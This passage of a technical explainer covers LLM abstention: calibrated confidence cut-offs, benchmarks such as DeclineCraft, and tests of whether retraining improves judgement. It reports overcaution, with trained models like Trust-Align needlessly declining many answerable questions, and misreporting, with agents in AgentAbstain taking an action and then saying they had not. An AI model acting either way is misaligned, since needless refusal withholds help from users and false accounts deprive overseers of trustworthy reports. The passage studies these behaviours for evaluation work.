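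The main test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten. The gate alone blocked none of the ten, but when two sources contradicted each other, it let through an unjustified answer 70% of the time. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so all three scores looked good.

The combined system declines if either part does, so it keeps every needless abstention from both. For the two GPT-4o models, it performed exactly as the instruction alone did, with one needless abstention and no unjustified answers. The gate reduced unjustified answers only for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, from three to two. One question in ten is very weak evidence about a rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

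A second test used 100 questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62 with the instruction and all 100 with the gate. But the overlap score is always 0 when there is no text, so the gate would probably also block many correct answers that the model gives from memory.

### Setting a cut-off on held-out data

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model. The system gets an answer and a confidence score for every question and shows the answer only if the score reaches the threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer needs held-out data, meaning labelled questions that were not used to train the model or design the score.

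The obvious choice is the loosest cut-off with an acceptable error rate on the held-out questions. That rate may be low by luck, and searching many cut-offs makes a lucky one easier to find. Zong and colleagues describe a safer method in an appendix to *I-CALM*. It fixes a list of M cut-offs in advance and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate at each. If k of the n accepted answers are wrong, the bound u is the solution of

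Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) u^j (1 − u)^{n−j} = δ/M,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the bounds is too low. In words, if the true error rate were u, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ/M. The developer picks the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of the displayed answers to be wrong. The developer has made the model answer 1,000 held-out questions without abstaining, considers five cut-offs and sets δ to 0.05, so the bound for each cut-off uses 0.05/5 = 0.01.

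| Lowest confidence shown | Answers shown | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.70 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.60 | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 10.5% |

The developer would choose 0.70 based on the observed rates, but should choose 0.90 based on the bounds. Choosing 0.90 reduces the number of right answers shown from 665 to 392, but with only 1,000 questions, the developer needs the higher value to be reasonably certain of meeting the limit.

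A limit on selective risk can also exclude answers that the break-even rule would show. The 200 answers with confidence from 0.80 up to 0.90 are 92% right, so showing them is worthwhile at a penalty of 9. A developer without a firm error limit would do better to choose the cut-off with the highest net score on the held-out data.

The further the true error rate is below the limit, the fewer questions are needed. With a 5% limit and no wrong answers among those accepted, one preset cut-off requires 59 accepted answers, five require 90, and the 101 that Zong and colleagues use require 149. At 40% coverage, getting 149 accepted answers takes about 370 questions. If 4% of the accepted answers are wrong, even one cut-off requires about 1,300 accepted answers.

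Zong and colleagues tried the method with GPT-5 mini, using a fifth of PopQA to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it. No cut-off met an error limit of 10%, so the system rejected every answer. With a limit of 20%, it accepted 16% of the answers under the full I-CALM prompt, and 14% of those were wrong. Under a simpler prompt with the same payoffs but no principles, it accepted 25%, and 17% of those were wrong. The prompt that works best when a model decides for itself whether to answer may therefore not work best with an outside cut-off.

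### What the guarantee covers

With δ at 0.05, at least 95% of possible held-out samples lead to a cut-off that meets the limit, or to rejecting everything. This assumes that held-out and future questions are drawn independently from the same population. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar upper bound and proves a guarantee under the slightly weaker condition that the order of the questions carries no information.

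Other methods offer a weaker guarantee: the limit holds only on average over many repetitions of the calibration. One developer's cut-off can then have an error rate above the limit if others have rates below it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves, with a counterexample, that an earlier method can fail to meet the limit even on average. At a 5% limit, each right answer adds 0.05 to a safety margin and each wrong one removes 0.95. The margin rises and falls as the cut-off loosens, and a search for the loosest acceptable cut-off tends to stop where the margin is high by chance. The paper's remedy starts from a cut-off that separate data has shown to be safe and moves only a limited distance beyond it.

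Both kinds of guarantee apply only to the average across all accepted answers. In the hospital example, 90% of the answers were right overall, but only a third of the "emergency" answers were. A developer who needs a limit for each group has to calibrate each group separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops methods for this case.

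The guarantee no longer applies when the questions change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* set an outside cut-off using TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the cut-off scored worse than the "I abstain" line, which had made the models decline most questions. A new model or prompt also changes the scores, so the guarantee is lost then too. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes its calibrated threshold as reusable only for a fixed model and deployment setting.

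Şenol's self-questioning prompt asks a model to rate its confidence in the facts it needs. Results with this prompt show how much the effect of a fixed cut-off can vary. The table gives results at a cut-off of 0.9 for 11 models on the questions about common misconceptions and for five models on 300 short questions from Natural Questions. The comparison prompt asks the model to reason and always answer.

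| Questions | Method | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Always answer | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| Misconceptions | Cut-off of 0.9 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 8.9% | 89.7% |
| Natural Questions | Always answer | 100% | 58.8% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Natural Questions | Cut-off of 0.9 | 83.0% | 55.6% | 27.4% | 67.0% |

The same cut-off gave a selective risk of about 10% on one set and 33% on the other. The trade-off was nevertheless better on Natural Questions, where the models lost 3 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 14 wrong ones. On the misconception questions, they lost 8 right answers per hundred to avoid 4 wrong ones.

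Şenol does not claim a guarantee, and these results could not support one that the error rate is at most 10%. GPT-5.5 answered about 751 of the 817 misconception questions and got about 71 of those wrong, or 9.5%. The 95% upper bound on that rate is 11.4%, even assuming that 0.9 was the only cut-off considered.

### Matching the method to the model and workload

Refusal tokens suit an open model that the developer can fine-tune, especially if different reasons for declining need different rates. The training data should include contrast examples, and the system must stop users from inserting the response token. If the developer can run the model but not retrain it, they can apply a cut-off outside the model, based on token probabilities or on an estimator that uses the model's internal activations, such as the SDM estimator.

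With a closed model, the developer may have access only to the text of its responses. The quickest change is to add a sentence to the prompt that permits the model to decline. This needs testing on answerable questions, because the same sentence can have almost no effect on one model and stop another from answering. If errors must stay within a firm limit, the developer can ask the model for a confidence figure or sample several answers, then set a cut-off using held-out data. Şenol notes that providers may change a hosted model without announcing a new version, so the developer should repeat these checks regularly.

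When the workload changes, the developer needs new labels from a random sample of recent questions. The sample should include questions the model declined, which it is then made to answer so that those answers can be labelled too. If mainly the mix of questions changes, a separate cut-off for each question type will control errors more reliably than one overall cut-off. For example, nurses' questions about phone extensions and about doses would each keep their own error limit, however many of each arrive. This takes more labelling, because each type needs enough accepted answers to bound its error rate.

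## Testing whether the model improved or only answers more often

A retrained model that answers more questions may have become better at telling which ones it can answer, or only more willing to try. A model that declines more raises the same doubt. A developer can find out by comparing the old and new models question by question:

1. Run both models on the same questions, with the same prompt, documents and grader.
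2. List the questions that changed from declined to answered, and those that changed the other way.
3. Score each list separately.
4. Compare the models at equal coverage.
5. Repeat the test on subjects and types of question that the training data did not include.

Suppose a developer retrains the museum assistant to reduce needless abstention, then asks both versions the same 1,000 questions. For simplicity, assume the two give the same answer whenever both attempt a question.

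| Who answers | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 620 | 475 | 145 |
| Only the new version | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Only the old version | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Neither | 180 | n/a | n/a |

The new version answers 80% of the questions, up from 64%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers falls from 75% to 72%. It gets 56% of the newly answered questions right, so answering them raises its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer but lowers it with the nurses' penalty of 9.

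The old version might have done just as well with a lower confidence threshold. To check, the developer forces it to answer the 360 questions it declined and keeps the 160 answers it is most confident about, which raises its coverage to 80% too. If 95 of those are right, both versions give 575 right answers, and retraining changed only how willing the assistant is to answer. If only 60 are right, the new version gives 35 more right answers at the same coverage. The new version may have learned more facts or become a better judge of its own answers. Comparing the two versions' accuracy when both are forced to answer every question shows how much of the gain comes from knowledge.

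*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the same comparison and calls the result Risk@Cov. A model trained to abstain usually has one level of coverage, while a confidence threshold can produce any level. The paper therefore adjusts the threshold until its coverage matches the trained model's, then compares the two error rates.

Some questions will switch between declined and answered by chance. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If there is no real difference between the models, each switch is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 30 unanswerable questions switch from declined to answered and 12 switch the other way. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

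### A benchmark built from new Minecraft pages

*DeclineCraft*, from October 2026, is a useful test on new material because it asks about facts that appeared after a fixed date. The tested models can search a 2,642-page copy of the wiki for the game *Minecraft*, saved on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions are based on facts from another 170 pages, all created after that date.

Copper horse armor, for example, has had a wiki page only since July 2025. When a player asks how many armor points it provides, the search finds leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. The model should say that the information is missing.

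The benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. For both kinds, a language model described a short scene from the older pages, took a fact from a related passage, and wrote a question about that fact. A second model checked whether the older pages contained the answer. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones. After they removed the names of items and other page titles, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds by their wording (AUROC 0.57).

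A model might still have learned the later facts in training, so the researchers asked the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the later pages existed. It must have been guessing from the game's older rules. No model with an unpublished cut-off date did better, so there is no sign that the later facts were in any model's training data. But models can guess the answers to some "unanswerable" questions, and the benchmark counts those correct guesses as failures.

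A judging model gives each response one of three labels:

- **Abstention.** Gemma 4 31B says that the context does not contain the answer and lists only the other kinds of horse armor.
- **Premise denial.** Qwen3 32B says that copper horse armor is not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points.
- **Attempted answer.** Llama 3.3 70B says that the armor provides 8 points. The real figure is 4.

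Only the first counts as correct. The museum's notice could disprove a false closing time, but the older pages cannot show that an item does not exist now. The judging model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled responses.

### Did Trust-Align learn which questions to decline?

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-Align, a training method for models that answer from supplied documents. It counts a question as answerable only if the documents support at least part of the reference answer. The researchers built 19,000 training examples, each with a response to prefer and a response to avoid. To get the responses to avoid, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, collected about 41,000 of its faulty responses and kept the worst. About a third of the faulty responses answered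 an unanswerable question, and about a fifth declined an answerable one.

The training uses direct preference optimization, with hard negatives as examples of responses to avoid. For Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning without the hard negatives scored within two points of the full method at deciding when to answer on all three main tests. The hard negatives therefore added little to abstention, though they usually improved the citations.

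The published scores on the same three tests imply the following results for Qwen2.5 7B. The figures before training come from a prompt with two worked examples.

| Test | Answerable attempted: before | After | Unanswerable declined: before | After | d′: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 97% | 71% | 17% | 62% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| QAMPARI | 85% | 62% | 56% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ELI5 | 98% | 43% | 21% | 85% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

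The model declined far more of the questions it should decline, but its discrimination, d′, did not rise on any test. On ExpertQA, which was not used in training, a Llama 3 8B model trained the same way declined about 93% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only about 38% of the answerable ones. Song and colleagues' combined score rose on all of these tests, so it did not show that discrimination had failed to improve.

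*DeclineCraft* compared two Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1, which was rewarded for saying what was missing, each with the Qwen2.5 model it was trained from. All the models received five passages from one search. The attempt rates in the first and third rows were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable attempted | Sum of the two | d′ | Answer accuracy |
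|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 97.6% | 133.3 | 1.6 | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 132.9 | 1.1 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 95.7% | 152.7 | 1.9 | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 132.4 | 1.1 | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 151.6 | 1.4 | n/a |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 160.8 | 1.8 | 44.9% |

Answer accuracy is the share of all answerable questions that a model gets right, with half credit for partly right answers.

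The researchers conclude that training moved these models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it. Adding the attempt rate and the correct abstention rate gives a simple check. The sum is 100 for a model that always answers, always declines, or declines at random. It stays the same if a model loses one point of attempts for each point of correct abstention it gains.

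Trust-Align 3B fits the claim almost exactly, since it gained 53.6 points on one rate and lost 54.0 on the other. The 7B model did worse than the claim suggests, and the sum of its two rates fell by 20 points. Abstain-R1 did better. Its sum is 27 points higher than that of the ordinary Qwen2.5 3B, and about 18 of those points come from its own prompt and the remaining 9 from training.

A constant sum does not prove that discrimination stayed the same, because moving a model's threshold can also change the sum. Comparing models at equal attempt rates is a stricter test. If Qwen2.5 3B had declined extra questions at random until it attempted 43.6% of the answerable ones, it would have reached about 71% correct abstention. If it had kept its d′ and only moved its threshold, it would have reached about 96%. Trust-Align 3B reached 89%, so its extra abstentions were better than random but probably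 worse than those Qwen2.5 3B would have made by moving its threshold. The 96% estimate depends on the model's scores following normal curves. A developer could measure the figure without that assumption by ranking the original model's answers by confidence.

Abstain-R1 does better in the same comparison. With the same prompt and attempt rate, the original model would have reached 77% or 78% correct abstention, compared with 88% for Abstain-R1.

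The researchers themselves compare Abstain-R1 with 40 other configurations, each combining a model and a thinking setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Abstain-R1 on correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions, so Abstain-R1 does not go beyond what other models achieve. This comparison is useful for choosing between models, but it cannot show whether training improved a particular 3-billion-parameter model.

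### The questions Trust-Align stopped answering

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. On those 395, the original model had an accuracy of 43.2%, and the other configurations averaged 65.7%. The original model's answers, used here in place of forced answers, show that many of the new abstentions were needless.

Trust-Align learned to answer only from documents, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory, but this difference doesn't explain most of the 395 abstentions. The search returned the passage containing the answer for all but about 63 (9%) of the answerable questions, so the model had that passage in at least 332 of the abstentions.

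Trust-Align also made the model less accurate on the questions it still answered. It scored 52.2% on these 305 questions, where the original model scored about 57%. Its score was slightly above the 50.3% accuracy on all the questions the original model attempted only because the questions it kept were somewhat easier. For the 7B models, accuracy on the questions still answered fell from about 65% to 57.4%.

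Over the whole benchmark, counting premise denials as wrong, Trust-Align 7B gave about 234 fewer right answers and 235 fewer wrong answers than the original model. These changes roughly cancel out if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (a penalty of 1). Trust-Align 3B gave about 185 fewer right answers and 354 fewer wrong ones, so it does better than its original model if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. These figures assume that 30% of questions are unanswerable, as in the benchmark. With fewer such questions, Trust-Align would look worse.

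### Retrieval helps, but repeated retrieval undoes part of the gain

*DeclineCraft* ran its 40 configurations in three ways: without documents, with five passages from one search, and with up to two further rounds of searching when the model rated the passages insufficient. In the second column of figures, answers that deny the question's premise count as correct.

| Documents | Correct abstention | With premise denials | Answerable attempted | Answer accuracy |
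|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 49.5% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 70.2% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Up to three rounds | 46.4% | 63.9% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. In 33 of those 38, the attempt rate also rose. A change in willingness to answer could not by itself raise both, so the documents apparently help models both to answer and to notice what is missing.

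The further rounds lowered correct abstention significantly in 30 configurations. Over the benchmark's 1,000 questions, they added about 6 right answers and removed about 30 correct abstentions. For example, one question asked for the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the game added after the cut-off. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to list them. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that the two were the same creature, and described the Magma Cube instead.

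The extra text may be part of the cause. In 11 models, raising the number of passages from five to ten in a single search lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searching lowered it to 44.9%. When the researchers reworded the search query and reordered the results by relevance, average correct abstention in 12 models also fell, from 54.7% to 49.8%, though few of the changes for individual models were statistically significant.

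Removing the scenes at the start of the questions raised correct abstention in ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%. Developers who test only short, bare questions may therefore overestimate how often their model will abstain when users include background.

### Thinking and premise denial

Thirteen of the models let the user turn thinking (extended reasoning before the answer) on or off. Without documents, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points, and the drop was significant in eight models. AbstentionBench had found a similar drop in reasoning models.

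In the paired responses, thinking changed 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. Of all the abstentions lost, 55% became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers. When it reasoned for longer, the model often replied that an item did not exist instead of replying that it did not know the item.

With documents from one search, thinking had close to zero average effect on correct abstention because it raised the rate by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3.4 points on average, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the drop in correct abstention in those seven models.

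Some of these findings depend on how the benchmark scores premise denial. If a denial counts as a correct abstention, one search still helps significantly in 32 configurations, and repeated searching still hurts in 22. But thinking without documents no longer lowers abstention, and instead raises it by 1.9 points on average. Release date also correlates with correct abstention at 0.47 under this looser rule, with newer models doing better, but has no significant link with it under the strict rule, which doesn't count denials.

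Counting denials can also change the ranking of models. After one search, Command A acknowledged missing knowledge on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 family did so on 35.1%. With denials included, the figures are 72.0% for Command A and 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 family.

The strict rule suits any subject that changes, such as a product range, a body of law or a museum's opening hours. A model that says copper horse armor does not exist is no help to a user who has just picked some up. The looser rule is more reasonable when the reference material is complete, because anything missing from it does not exist. *DeclineCraft*'s prompt did not warn models that the game might contain newer items, and such a warning might prevent many of the denials. A developer should report denials separately so that readers can apply either rule.

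### Searching on questions that nobody can answer

The unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft* have answers, but on pages that the models cannot reach. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on questions that no search could settle, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Half of the benchmark's 1,188 questions are answerable, and these are similar in length and subject to the unanswerable ones. Models could search up to ten times.

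Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on unanswerable questions from about 54% to 48%. Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3 3B. For the other eight models, average abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the overall average overstates the harm, though there is still some.

This result seems to conflict with the benefit of a single search in *DeclineCraft*, probably because the questions differ. A model can see that copper is missing from a page that lists every other kind of horse armor, but pages about past World Cups don't show that nobody can know the 2030 winner. Xie and colleagues' models could also keep searching, and repeated searching lowered abstention in *DeclineCraft* too. When they let o4-mini search more often, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while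 its abstention kept falling.

How often a model abstains depends greatly on what the search finds. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant passages seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them suggested that there was none. The second group of questions may simply have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten invented documents for each question, all suggesting that it had no answer, raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked those documents highly.

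Adding examples of suitable abstentions to the prompt did more. It raised the same six models' average abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. A developer should try this before retraining, and should give the old model the same prompt when measuring what retraining adds.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after several answerable ones, while its abstention rate stayed level or rose slightly after several unanswerable ones. A model that passes a test of single questions may therefore do worse late in a long conversation, after answering many questions successfully.

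### Models that can act

When a model can book flights or delete files, graders also need to check its actions, because its words may not match what it did. In AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks, Liu and colleagues inspected both the final message and the record of actions. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then said or implied that it had not. A grader that reads only the message would count these runs as successful abstentions.

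The two best models on the paired tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had almost the same score but different weaknesses. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining better, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining.

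### Faults, signs and remedies

Comparing the old and new models can reveal several faults, and more of the same training data would make some of them worse.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is only more willing to answer | At equal coverage, the old model's forced answers are as accurate | Set a threshold on the old model, or add contrastive pairs |
| The model is only more cautious | Correct and needless abstentions rise together, and d′ does not improve | Add answerable look-alikes and reduce the share of "I don't know" examples |
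| The abstention labels are out of date | The new model is often right when forced to answer questions labelled "I don't know" | Test the current model again and relabel its training questions |
| Training has damaged the answers | Accuracy falls on questions that both models attempt | Mix in more ordinary answers and train for less time |
| The prompt causes the change | The old model changes almost as much with the new prompt | Keep the new prompt and check whether retraining adds anything |
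| The model relies on a cue in the wording | It declines every question that contains a certain word, whatever the documents say | Pair each question with documents that do and do not answer it |
| Abstention does not carry over | The gain disappears on a new subject or reason for declining | Add examples of the missing kind and test on another unseen set |
| The model denies what it cannot check | It says that a recent item does not exist | Say in the prompt that the sources may be out of date, and train on replies that admit the gap |
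| Searching wears down abstention | Correct abstention falls with each round while accuracy stays level | Limit the rounds and add examples of abstention to the prompt |
| The model acts before it declines | The action record contradicts the final message | Require a check before any action that the model cannot undo |
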